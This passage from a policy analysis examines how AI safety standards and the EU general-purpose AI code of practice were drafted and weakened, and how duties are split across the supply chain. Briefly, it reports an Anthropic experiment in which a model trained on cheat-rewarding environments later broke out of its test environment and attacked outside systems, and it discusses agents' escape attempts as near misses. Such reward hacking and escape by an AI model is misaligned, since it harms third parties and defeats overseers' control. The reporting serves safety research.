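Some clauses require companies to describe a practice rather than adopt it. The Seoul signatories agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their models' risks, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so. The admission has some value, because journalists and customers can hold it against the company. ISO/IEC's drafting rules similarly let suppliers of complex products provide a list of performance data instead of meeting exhaustive performance requirements, but they do not allow this for health and safety requirements.

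Exemptions that require a justification are harder to judge, because the justification is often sound. Ziosi and colleagues report that OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to redact or summarise what it discloses to protect its intellectual property or security. Some redactions are reasonable, since the full results of a bioweapons test could help someone make a weapon. But the public can't tell whether a redaction hides dangerous details or an embarrassing score. A clause can solve this by requiring the company to show the full text to an outsider who confirms the reason for the redaction.

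The last device makes a duty depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the competitor. The reasoning is that one company's restraint achieves little if the same capability is already on sale elsewhere. But if every developer has such a clause, the least careful one can loosen the rules for all of them. A common standard is supposed to prevent this, but it would fail to do so if its drafters copied the clause.

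One way to test a clause is to imagine the least cooperative company that could honestly claim to comply with it. For example, a first draft might read, "Developers shall have an outside laboratory test every model for dangerous capabilities before release." After a few rounds of comments, it might read, "Developers of models above the threshold should describe how outside parties take part in testing, as appropriate." Each edit may have had a reasonable explanation, but a developer that has never given outsiders access to its models could now comply.

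### ISO/IEC 42001: compulsory process, selectable controls

ISO/IEC 42001 is useful for seeing what strict wording achieves, because a company can obtain a certificate under it. The standard covers an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures the organisation uses to run its work. Ziosi and colleagues point out that risk management is only one part of such a system.

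The core requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. An organisation must define what its management system covers, adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat risks, and consider how its AI systems affect individuals and society. It must also ensure its staff are competent, keep records, audit itself, report the results to senior management and correct any failures. It must meet all of these requirements to claim conformity, but it decides what the system covers and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

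Annex A lists 38 controls, or specific measures, in nine groups that range from AI policies to dealings with suppliers and customers. One control is to define and document how the organisation will verify and validate an AI system, with criteria for doing so. Another is to have a plan for telling users about incidents. The annex is normative and its controls say "shall", so a casual reader would assume that all 38 are compulsory. In fact the organisation selects them:

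1. It decides which controls it needs for the risks it has found.
2. It compares its choice with Annex A to check that it has missed nothing necessary, and adds controls of its own if the annex doesn't cover a risk.
3. It writes a statement of applicability, which gives its reasons for including or excluding controls.
4. Its management approves the treatment plan and accepts the risks that remain.

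Annex B gives guidance on carrying out each control. The organisation doesn't have to explain why it follows or ignores that guidance.

Letting organisations exclude controls is sensible in a standard meant for every kind of organisation. A firm that buys a chatbot for its help desk has little use for controls on preparing training data. The written reasons also let an auditor challenge a poorly justified exclusion, which isn't possible when a company can ignore a plain "should" without explanation.

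The weakness is that the reasons depend on the organisation's own risk assessment. If a developer rates the chance that its model will help with a cyberattack as low, it can justify light controls, and its statement of applicability will be consistent with that rating. An auditor can ask whether the developer followed its method and whether the rating is plausible, but the standard doesn't set a level of hacking ability at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

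A certificate therefore shows that an outside auditor examined the management system within a stated scope and found it met the requirements. For a frontier developer, this has some value because it means that somebody is responsible for risk, records exist and there is a procedure for following up failures. But the certificate doesn't show that a model passed any particular test. One developer could refuse to release a model that completes more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks, another could set the limit at 80%, and both could hold the same certificate. The scope may cover only one division or product and leave out the newest model. These certificates usually last three years, with yearly checks, and a frontier developer may release several models in that time. Buyers would learn more from the scope and the statement of applicability than from the certificate.

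### Why committees produce optional clauses

Members of a standards committee usually disagree because the same text would benefit some more than others. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, model this as a war of attrition. Two firms each propose a solution, and each knows only the quality of its own. The committee adopts one proposal when the other's sponsor gives in. Both firms gain from a good standard, but the winner gains more, perhaps because its products already comply. If the winning proposal has quality q, its sponsor receives Wq and the other firm receives Lq, where W is larger than L. The "vested interest" is v = (W − L)/L.

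Neither firm receives anything until they agree, so holding out is costly for both. A firm with a better proposal gains more from winning and holds out longer, which means that the better proposal wins. The price is delay. A firm whose proposal has quality q gives in at time

t(q) = (v/r) × [log μ − log K(q)],

where r is the rate at which the firms discount the future, μ is the average quality of proposals, and K(q) is the part of that average that comes from proposals of quality q or better. Doubling the vested interest doubles the wait.

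For example, suppose that quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and that the weaker of the two proposals scores 0.5. If the winner gets twice as much as the loser, the formula implies that delay destroys a quarter of the standard's value before the weaker side gives in. If the winner gets four times as much, delay destroys 58%. A neutral member with a casting vote could reduce this loss, even without knowing which proposal is better, which is a reason to have independent directors apart from their honesty or expertise. If the winner gets twice as much, the best time for the neutral member to pick a proposal at random is when delay has destroyed about 11% of the value.

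Farrell and Simcoe's model excludes compromise, but they note that many real standards contain "vendor specific options", which let companies keep their differences. An option ends the war of attrition because no company has to concede. It works against the people who wanted the standard to make the companies behave alike, and they are often absent from the drafting. Taking part is expensive, so firms with a stake in a particular result tend to be overrepresented.

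Safety rules fit the model imperfectly, and the mismatch probably makes the problem worse. The model assumes that both firms prefer either proposal to having no standard. This is plausible for compatibility standards, since a phone is of little use if it can't connect to other phones. But a developer may be content with no safety rule, in which case it loses nothing by waiting. The members who want a rule have to win that developer's consent, and weaker wording is one of the few things they can offer.

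Evidence from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, suggests that commercial stakes slow committees down. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) studied 2,601 drafts submitted to the IETF between 1993 and 2003. During the 1990s the IETF changed from a largely academic group into a mostly commercial one. For each working group, Simcoe calculated a "suit-to-beard ratio", the share of email domains on its mailing list that ended in .com or .net.

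Commercial groups might have had harder problems to solve, so Simcoe compared standards with the IETF's informational and experimental documents. These go through the same process but carry no endorsement, so companies have little reason to fight over them. Relative to these documents, each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the development of a standard. Participation rose by 30 points, which implies about eight months of extra deliberation for a typical standard.

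Simcoe measured delay, not the strength of clauses, so his result supports only half of the explanation. He also had to correct for authors who moved a disputed draft to the unendorsed track, where it would meet less resistance. This closely resembles moving a disputed clause to an informative annex. One protocol for looking up the names of devices on a local network went through 48 revisions as a candidate standard before the IETF published it as an informational document, which nobody has to comply with.

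A company can also avoid a demanding committee by going to another one. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, analyse how a sponsor chooses a certifier for its product. A tough certifier is more likely to refuse, but its approval persuades more users. A sponsor with an attractive product needs less help persuading users, so it chooses a friendlier certifier and concedes less to them, while a sponsor with a weaker product has to accept a tougher certifier.

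*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) tested this theory on nearly 60 bodies. Those friendlier to sponsors required smaller concessions on patent licensing, and the relationship was stronger in fields with many bodies to choose from. Because the study looked at patent licensing, it is only indirect evidence about safety.

Lerner and Tirole's theory implies that leading AI developers can choose a lenient certifier, because customers already want their models. In the theory, users protect themselves by giving less weight to a lenient certifier's approval. But the victim of a cyberattack carried out with someone else's AI model never chose that model or read its certificate. Pressure from users will therefore produce less safety than the public needs, even if every user is well informed.

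### Publishing early and hardening later

However, a recommendation published this year may do more than a requirement published in four years, and the committee can make it a requirement once companies have tried it. Under ISO/IEC procedure, a committee that can't settle the technical issues in time may publish a Technical Specification, which may later become a full standard. A Technical Specification can contain requirements and needs approval from only two-thirds of the participating members who vote. The rule that a quarter of all votes can block a text does not apply.

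The IETF has moved tentative documents toward becoming standards. It published a proposal for managing network congestion as an experimental document, without endorsing it, so that engineers could try it. Simcoe reports that the underlying ideas later came back as a candidate standard. But engineers had a common interest in finding out whether the method worked, and a safety rule that costs companies money is harder to strengthen this way.

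The PCI Security Standards Council, founded by five card companies, publishes the security standard for businesses that handle payment card data. Version 4.0, published in March 2022, contained 64 new requirements. Thirteen took effect immediately for anyone assessed under the new version. The other 51 were "best practice" until 31 March 2025 and became compulsory after that date, as scheduled.

Hardening was likely in this case because the original text set a date for the stricter rule, and the card companies could enforce it through their contracts with banks and merchants. Anyone who opposed the change had to persuade the Council to reopen the matter. An ordinary "should" in an AI standard has no such date, so someone has to propose the stricter version later, and by then the original objectors may have built their products and procedures around the option. An AI committee could copy the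 card industry by writing, for example, that outside testing before release is recommended until 1 January 2028 and required from then on.

Bargaining over the requirements continued after the deadline was set. In January 2025, two months before that deadline, the Council removed two of the new requirements from the short questionnaire for online merchants that outsource card processing. Both dealt with malicious scripts on payment pages. These merchants now had to confirm that their sites were not susceptible to script attacks.

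## Worked example: the EU code of practice from first draft to final text

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a set of commitments that companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. Its writers published three drafts before the final version of July 2025, so outsiders can see how individual clauses changed. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold that Google proposes for the United States. The chapter's drafters assumed that only five to 15 companies would have to meet these duties, according to their statement accompanying the final text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

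### Who wrote the code and who commented

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, chose 13 independent experts to chair the drafting groups. It looked for people with no financial interests at stake. Over 1,000 stakeholders contributed, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Nine of the experts wrote the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). One of the nine, Marta Ziosi, was also lead author of the memo that compared companies' safety frameworks.

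An opening consultation drew 427 submissions by September 2024. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, model providers had their own workshop on 23 October, three weeks before the first draft came out on 14 November. Nearly a thousand participants could then discuss the draft in working groups. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* (2024) gives 28 November as the deadline for written comments. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) dates the second draft to 19 December and the third to 11 March 2025. The chairs received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. They published the final text on 10 July, ten weeks after the legal deadline and about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect.

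The chairs continued to hold separate workshops for providers, and the Commission planned extra ones for civil society in the last round. Meeting providers separately was practical because they know best what a test costs and how long it takes, but it also gave them a second chance to argue against a clause.

The chairs decided what to do with each comment and nobody voted on the text, so objectors could not block a clause as they can under ISO/IEC's rules. Developers still had leverage because signing was voluntary, and a code that none of them signed would have been of little use. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, also had to assess whether the code was adequate.

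Unlike ISO standards, the code uses "Signatories commit to" and "Signatories will" for requirements that apply to any company that signs, and "are encouraged to" for recommendations.

### Testing by outside evaluators

The chairs proposed outside testing in the first draft, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made external risk assessment a separate commitment. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required independent assessment before a model went on the market "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". It also required companies to facilitate "exploratory" assessments by outsiders after release.

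The clause on external assessments became one of the most disputed. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* reports that industry bodies called the assessments "burdensome". Microsoft made a detailed case against them in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. Its German subsidiary sent this paper to Germany's economy ministry on 8 April 2025, according to the entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* in the German parliament's lobby register (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025). The chairs had stopped taking written comments nine days earlier, but Germany was still represented on the AI Board.

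Microsoft argued that the AI Act lets a company choose between internal and external testing, so the code could not insist on outsiders. It added that few experts could assess systemic risks at the level of the model, and that nobody had yet established how to tell whether an external test was valid. Compulsory tests would therefore use up scarce staff and money without a clear benefit. Microsoft wanted the code merely to encourage outside assessment before release, and only if three conditions were met:

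- The model posed additional risks compared with existing models.
- The company lacked the internal expertise to assess them.
- The company could find qualified assessors.

interface (2025), a European think tank, defended the requirement. It argued that outside assessments keep companies' safety processes honest and protect citizens' rights, and that the assurance they provide would help European AI innovation.

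The final text kept the requirement for external evaluation after discussions about removing it, according to *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). "Adequately qualified independent external evaluators" must test the model for each systemic risk. A company is exempt if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or if it searches early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none.

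These exceptions resemble two of Microsoft's conditions, but that doesn't show that Microsoft obtained them. The third draft already had a version of the first. The condition the chairs left out, a lack of internal expertise, would have mattered most. Frontier developers employ many of the world's specialists in testing their own models, so nearly every developer could have claimed that it didn't need outsiders.

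The exception for scarce evaluators mostly makes the duty workable. Without it, a shortage of testers could keep a safe model off the market or push a company into hiring unqualified ones. A company that uses the exception must justify it to the AI Office and treat the missing test as an added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. It could still misuse the exception, because it judges who is qualified and the code doesn't specify how early a search must begin or what fee counts as a serious offer.

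The "similarly safe" exception is reasonable for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. But any model on the market before the code's publication can serve as the reference if the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A company could therefore skip outside testing of a new model because it resembles an old one that no outsider tested. The most advanced models will rarely qualify, since they usually outscore their predecessors.

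The final text also gives outsiders a role after release. A company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe. It must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators. It normally can't delay publishing their findings by more than 30 business days, and it can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. This partly answers Nguyen and colleagues' complaint that evaluators need a company's permission for each release.

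### Which risks every company must assess

The final text names four risks that every signatory must assess for every model the chapter covers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The main dispute was about the risks missing from this list. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) objected that the third draft's compulsory list left out discrimination and privacy violations. CDT pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk covers negative effects on fundamental rights.

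Seven members of the European Parliament, all lead negotiators on the AI Act for their political groups, made a similar complaint to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They wrote that assessing and mitigating various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The word "suddenly" implies that earlier drafts had made at least some of this work compulsory.

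Bitkom, the German digital industry association, said that fundamental-rights and societal risks were poorly defined and that there were hardly any established methods for identifying and assessing them. A company could therefore spend a lot on an assessment and still not know whether it had complied.

Microsoft wanted to shorten the compulsory list further by moving harmful manipulation to an appendix of risks that companies would only be encouraged to consider. It argued that manipulation depends mostly on how a company builds a model into a product, and that the Act already bans manipulative techniques in AI systems. The chairs kept manipulation on the list. Others thought the list included speculative risks too readily. *EU AI Act* (2025), a contributor's article on Hugging Face's site, criticized the third draft for enshrining "two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk".

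The final text gives the missing risks an intermediate status. Before deciding which systemic risks a model poses, a company must list candidates, and it "will draw upon" examples that include discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes. It must also describe this process to the AI Office. These requirements are stronger than the encouragement in the third draft, but the company decides which candidates to consider further.

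To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Discrimination will often fail the first condition, because weak models can discriminate as well as powerful ones when screening job applications. A developer could therefore consider discrimination, explain why it isn't systemic and do no further work on it. Supporters of the change can reply that the Act has separate rules for AI used in hiring. CDT's objection still has force, because the Act's definition mentions fundamental rights and the code makes it easy for companies to exclude risks to those rights.

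The code requires companies to address four risks but sets no common threshold for what is acceptable. For each risk, a company must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also add a safety margin, and it may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Because each company chooses its own levels, safety frameworks can continue to differ between companies.

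### What the AI Office receives and what the public sees

The first draft based its reporting requirements on two documents, a safety framework for the company and a report on each model. According to The Decoder, it would also have required companies to notify the EU two weeks before they began training a model with systemic risk. The final version of the chapter keeps both documents but does not require notice before training. The Act itself requires companies to notify the Commission about these models. Under the chapter, a company must complete its framework within four weeks of that notification and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market.

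The model report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable. It includes all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so the AI Office can check the company's interpretation of the scores. The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version first. The full report must still contain everything, but the AI Office may receive it after the model's public release.

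The duty to publish is much weaker. The third draft required companies to publish information "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". The final text requires summaries "if and insofar as necessary" for the same purpose, and companies may remove sensitive commercial information or anything that would undermine their safeguards. They don't need to publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to an earlier one. The company makes the first judgement about what is necessary, so an outside researcher may see much less than the AI Office.

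Developers' two main objections to the reporting rules were the administrative burden and the risk to trade secrets. Twelve digital industry associations called the third draft an improvement but said its reporting duties were still too heavy, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. Microsoft's concern about trade secrets was mainly with the form that documents how a company built its model. It wanted to give ranges instead of exact figures for the amount of training data, and to omit details of unusual model designs. After the final text came out, BSA (2025), a trade group that represents Microsoft and other software companies, welcomed its "protections of trade secrets".

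Microsoft also wanted to remove reports of near misses, situations that could have become serious incidents but did not. The third draft had required companies to track and report them. Under the final text, a near miss doesn't require an incident report by itself. The company includes near misses in its report on a serious incident if they appear to be connected, and it may have to update its model report if a near miss undermines its reasons for thinking the model safe. This weakens the duty, because a regulator can learn something useful from an agent's failed attempt to break out of a test environment before any damage occurs, and the company may now be the only one that knows about the attempt.

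Incidents that cause serious harm have strict reporting deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death, counted from the day it learns that its model was involved.

| Clause | First and second drafts | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Requirement | Conditional requirement: not if the model is "sufficiently safe" | Conditional requirement, with two exceptions |
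| Risks to fundamental rights | At least partly compulsory, by the MEPs' account | Recommendation | Requirement to consider them; full assessment only if the company finds them systemic |
| Model report to the AI Office | Requirement | Requirement | Requirement |
| Information for the public | A separate commitment in the second draft | Conditional requirement | Conditional requirement, limited to summaries |
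| Source | The Decoder; European Commission; Agence Europe | European Commission; *Key Considerations* | Future of Life Institute |

### Changes that attracted less attention

The number of commitments for models with systemic risk fell from 19 in the second draft to 16 in the third and 10 in the final text. The chairs merged many of them, so the count alone doesn't show that the code became weaker.

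The second draft attached "key performance indicators" to its measures to track whether a company was carrying them out, and the chairs expected to add more detail later. In the third draft, they dropped the indicators and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. The indicators were preliminary, and poor ones would have encouraged companies to optimize for the metric. But good ones would have let the AI Office compare signatories on the same scale, whereas now it has to judge each company's explanation separately.

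In the third draft, companies committed to not retaliating against workers who told the AI Office about systemic risks, but the final text only requires companies to promote "a healthy risk culture" and lists non-retaliation as one example of what that might look like. EU whistleblower law still applies, but the chairs warned of gaps in current protections and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated reporting channel. Of all the changes, this one is the hardest to defend as a practical necessity, since promising not to punish an employee puts little burden on a company.

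The final text weakened the security clause only in part. The third draft required companies to protect unreleased model weights to at least the third level on a scale developed by RAND. The final text lets each company define its own security goal, but the goal must cover attackers comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million, which is specific enough to check. A company may also replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective, which is the sort of flexibility that Bitkom praised in the code. The clause weakened most at the top of the scale, where the third draft also called for higher RAND levels and the final text leaves companies to work out which stronger attackers to expect.

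### Signing all, part or none of the code

By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing and Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, an online account of the drafting groups. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Microsoft signed a text that still contained several clauses it had opposed, including compulsory outside testing and the placement of manipulation on the main list.

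A company that refuses to sign still has to meet the AI Act's requirements, and the EU can fine it for a breach. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that such a company must show compliance by other means and may face closer scrutiny from regulators. Meta, for example, could assess the same dangers with its own methods, but it would have to persuade the AI Office that those methods were good enough. xAI is in the same position on transparency and copyright.

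Signing gives a company a more predictable way to show compliance, but the third draft stated that following the code was not "conclusive evidence" of it. A company with an unusual way of testing its models might reasonably prefer not to sign and to defend its method directly. Not signing also appeals to a company that wants to do less and expects the AI Office to have too few staff to challenge it. The chairs saw this problem and called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, warning that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years.

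### Revision and the push for industry-led rules

The chairs wanted reviews on a regular schedule, such as every two years, which would put the first in mid-2027. They also suggested that, in very rare cases, emergency updates could take effect immediately. Revision may reopen the bargaining over signatures, because the third draft left open whether signatories would have to sign each update. If they must, a company that dislikes a stricter version can stay with the old one or leave.

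In 2026 the developers began asking for a larger role in writing the rules. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reported on 2 September that Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could deal with cybersecurity risks and prevent a "race to the bottom". The companies also wanted more coordination on the pace of development. Governments were then examining recent hacking incidents involving AI agents.

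Speed is a good argument for their proposal. The code took nine months to write, and the models its chairs named as the most advanced in July 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, were soon out of date. The chairs had partly allowed for this by writing many clauses to require methods that are "at least state-of-the-art" without naming a particular test, so the duty becomes stricter as testing improves.

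The drafting history also suggests what could change if companies wrote the code themselves. Microsoft's proposals would have made outside testing optional, shortened the list of compulsory risks and ended the reporting of near misses. The independent chairs accepted only part of this. Google DeepMind or Anthropic might write a stricter text than Microsoft would, but an industry body would still have to settle such disagreements among its members, without an independent chair to overrule them.

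Industry agreements can already influence the code without a revision. The code's glossary defines "best practice" as whatever providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk. If the Standards Authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on a common method for testing cyberattack skills, signatories could cite it as best practice in Europe. They would still need to do more where the code requires the state of the art, which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice.

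## Assigning the duty: developers, suppliers or buyers

A strict clause achieves little if it binds a company that can't prevent the harm. Drafters can assign a duty to the frontier developer, its suppliers or its customers. Often more than one of them could carry it out, and each would prefer that another did.

### The supply chain

Chip designers such as Nvidia sell processors to cloud companies, which rent computing power to developers. Data firms hire people to write, label and rank the examples a model learns from. Other firms build training environments, which are simulated tasks that score a model's attempts during training. Testing firms check models for dangerous abilities before release. The developer combines these products and services to produce the finished model, which business customers build into products such as help desks or medical software. Some companies fill several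 of these roles. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud and trains models.

| Link | What the firm controls | A duty that a standard could place on it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Who receives large numbers of processors | Keep records of customers |
| Cloud company | Who rents enough computing power to train a frontier model | Verify customers' identity and report very large training runs |
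| Data firm | Workers' pay and conditions | Pay a living wage |
| Maker of training environments | Which behaviour earns a reward | Repair tasks that a model can pass by cheating |
| Testing firm | The test network and its targets | Keep the model inside the test |
| Frontier developer | Training, safeguards and release | Assess the model's risks and reduce them |
| Business customer | How people use the model | Supervise its use and report failures |

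A defect in a training environment can cause harm later, through the model trained on it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating or could be made to. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations' systems. Anthropic had already frozen changes to its real training environments for about a month that spring and found problems in more than 10% of them. Whoever builds an environment can repair a faulty task most easily, but only the developer can see what a model has learned from all its environments together. If the developer buys its environments, a sensible standard would have the supplier check the tasks and the developer check the trained model.

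### What decides where a duty should fall

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. A testing firm can close a network connection in minutes. The developer would first need access to the testing firm's systems, and protecting against the same risk from the outside would require every company on the internet to improve its defences. On this reasoning, the testing firm should have the duty to close the connection.

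The firm that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost may be hard to inspect. Outsiders can't easily see how long a data firm's workers rest between disturbing images, for example, whereas a cloud company's bills show how much computing power a customer rented. Drafters sometimes assign the duty to a firm that is slightly worse placed to prevent the harm because an inspector can check whether it has complied.

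The number of firms matters because an inspector can visit a handful of chip designers but not every business that uses a chatbot. Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) analyses rules that require a third party to block misconduct by refusing to cooperate, as when an accountant declines to sign false accounts. Cloud companies could play this role in AI, but the arrangement fails if a customer can find another supplier that doesn't check.

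The firm that carries a duty may also pass on the cost. In a competitive market, the share of a small extra cost that buyers end up paying is

S / (S + D),

where S is the percentage by which sellers change their supply when the price changes by 1%, and D is the same measure for buyers' demand. If S is 3 and D is 1, buyers pay three-quarters of the cost, whether the rule names the buyer or the seller. This works only if the price can change. A data firm halfway through a fixed-price contract has to absorb the cost of a new safety rule or take it out of its workers' pay.

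A firm must also be able to pay for the harm it causes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell showed that a company with few assets has too little reason to be careful, because it can't lose more than it owns. This is a reason to put at least part of a duty on the large companies in a supply chain.

The makeup of the committee that wrote a standard often explains why a duty fell to developers, suppliers or buyers, although it has no bearing on who should hold that duty.

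### Why buyers' rules bind their suppliers

When buyers write the rules, they usually assign the duties to producers. This is reasonable, since the producer runs the factory or the test and can change how it works. Buyers can also easily enforce the rules by stopping their orders, while a supplier that refuses to serve a careless buyer mostly hurts itself. Card companies used the same advantage when they wrote security rules for the businesses that accept their cards.

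A buyer's price and deadline can make a supplier's duty hard to perform. A brand's code of conduct may require a factory to avoid excessive overtime, while the brand itself changes an order a week before shipment. If the code binds only the factory, an auditor records a breach by the factory and doesn't examine the order.

Frontier developers buy data, training environments and tests, and three of them are planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Unless suppliers get seats on it, its rules for testing firms could be stricter than its rules for the developers that hire them. Testing firms are already in a weak position. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between outside evaluators and the companies they assess. Developers are also sellers, so if they write the rules, they can shift duties onto their customers too.

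### DNA synthesis: duties on sellers and on publicly funded buyers

Laboratories order custom-made DNA from specialised companies, and someone could order parts of a dangerous virus. In 2009 several large sellers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its protocol requires members to compare every ordered gene with a database of dangerous sequences, check who the customer is and keep records. The seller is the obvious choice for this duty, because it sees both the sequence and the customer, and there are far fewer sellers than laboratories. The consortium has said that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, but a customer they refuse can still try sellers outside the consortium.

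The US government put the duty on buyers instead. In a 2024 framework, the White House science office told recipients of federal research money to buy only from sellers that screened their orders. The government already controlled its own grants, so it didn't need a new law to regulate the sellers. The rule could also affect attackers who have no grant, because a seller that starts screening to keep its university customers will normally screen everyone.

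The buyer's duty was supposed to take effect in spring 2025. That May, President Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a replacement. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 would still bind federally funded institutions, and would replace sellers' voluntary declarations with enforcement. In early 2026, senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would have the Commerce Department regulate the sellers directly.

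The American rule was easy to create and suspend because each step needed only a decision by the executive. The consortium's protocol continued throughout, but it does not bind sellers that never joined.

### Garment factories: the Bangladesh Accord

From the 1990s, clothing brands adopted codes of conduct for their suppliers' factories and paid auditors to check compliance. On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. Auditors had checked two of the factories inside against a European business code, but their audits did not cover the building's structure.

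Within weeks, brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. It ran for five years, and more than 200 brands eventually joined. The Accord still required factories to make repairs, but it also gave the brands duties of their own:

- They paid for independent inspections, contributing up to $500,000 a year each according to how much they bought.
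- They had to require their suppliers to accept inspection and carry out repairs, and to stop buying from those that refused.
- They had to negotiate prices or other terms, such as loans, that made the repairs financially feasible.
- They promised to keep ordering from Bangladesh for the first two years, so that a brand couldn't avoid the cost by leaving.

Companies and unions had equal numbers of seats on the steering committee, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. If the committee couldn't settle a dispute, either side could take it to binding arbitration and ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the award.

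The Accord's engineers inspected more than 1,600 factories and published their findings. By the time the agreement ended in 2018, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections, according to the Accord. Many repairs were late, often because factory owners and brands disagreed about who should pay.

The unions took two brands to arbitration in 2016, at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They alleged that the brands had neither made their suppliers complete repairs on time nor helped make the repairs affordable. In September 2017 the tribunal ruled that it could hear the claims. Both brands, whose names remained confidential, then settled, and the second agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs at more than 150 factories. The tribunal therefore never decided how much help a brand had to give before repairs counted as "financially feasible".

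The Accord gave parties other than the buyers a way to make a buyer pay. Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies refused to accept this legal liability and formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which the companies controlled without union votes. By the end of 2018, the Alliance reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs. The two schemes covered different groups of factories, and each reported on its own results. Still, the Alliance's figure suggests that the Accord's repairs also owed much to inspections and the threat of lost orders, not only to the binding duty on buyers.

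### Content labels: duties on producers but not on platforms

Under C2PA's specification for signed records of a file's origin, makers of cameras, editing programs and AI image generators can attach a record, and software can detect whether someone has changed it. But the specification doesn't oblige social networks, where most people see images, to show the record or even preserve it.

The Washington Post tested eight platforms in October 2025 by uploading an AI-generated video that carried a record of its origin. Only YouTube told viewers anything about where the video came from, and it put the notice in the description, where few would look.

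Nearly every consideration favours assigning the duty to the platforms. A few large ones reach billions of people, they can display a label cheaply, and an inspector can check them by uploading a file. Google and Meta both run platforms and sit on C2PA's steering committee, which may help to explain the gap. Google proposes a C2PA mandate for "generative AI services" that would let companies choose labels to suit the context, so that users don't suffer "label fatigue".

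Label fatigue is a real problem. In 2024, photographers complained when Meta marked their pictures "Made with AI" after they made small edits with ordinary software, and Meta changed the wording. But a law can require platforms to keep provenance records and make them available without requiring a large warning on every picture. For example, from January 2027, California requires large platforms to let users see provenance data that arrives with a file and forbids them from knowingly removing it.

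### Data work: guidelines addressed to the buyer

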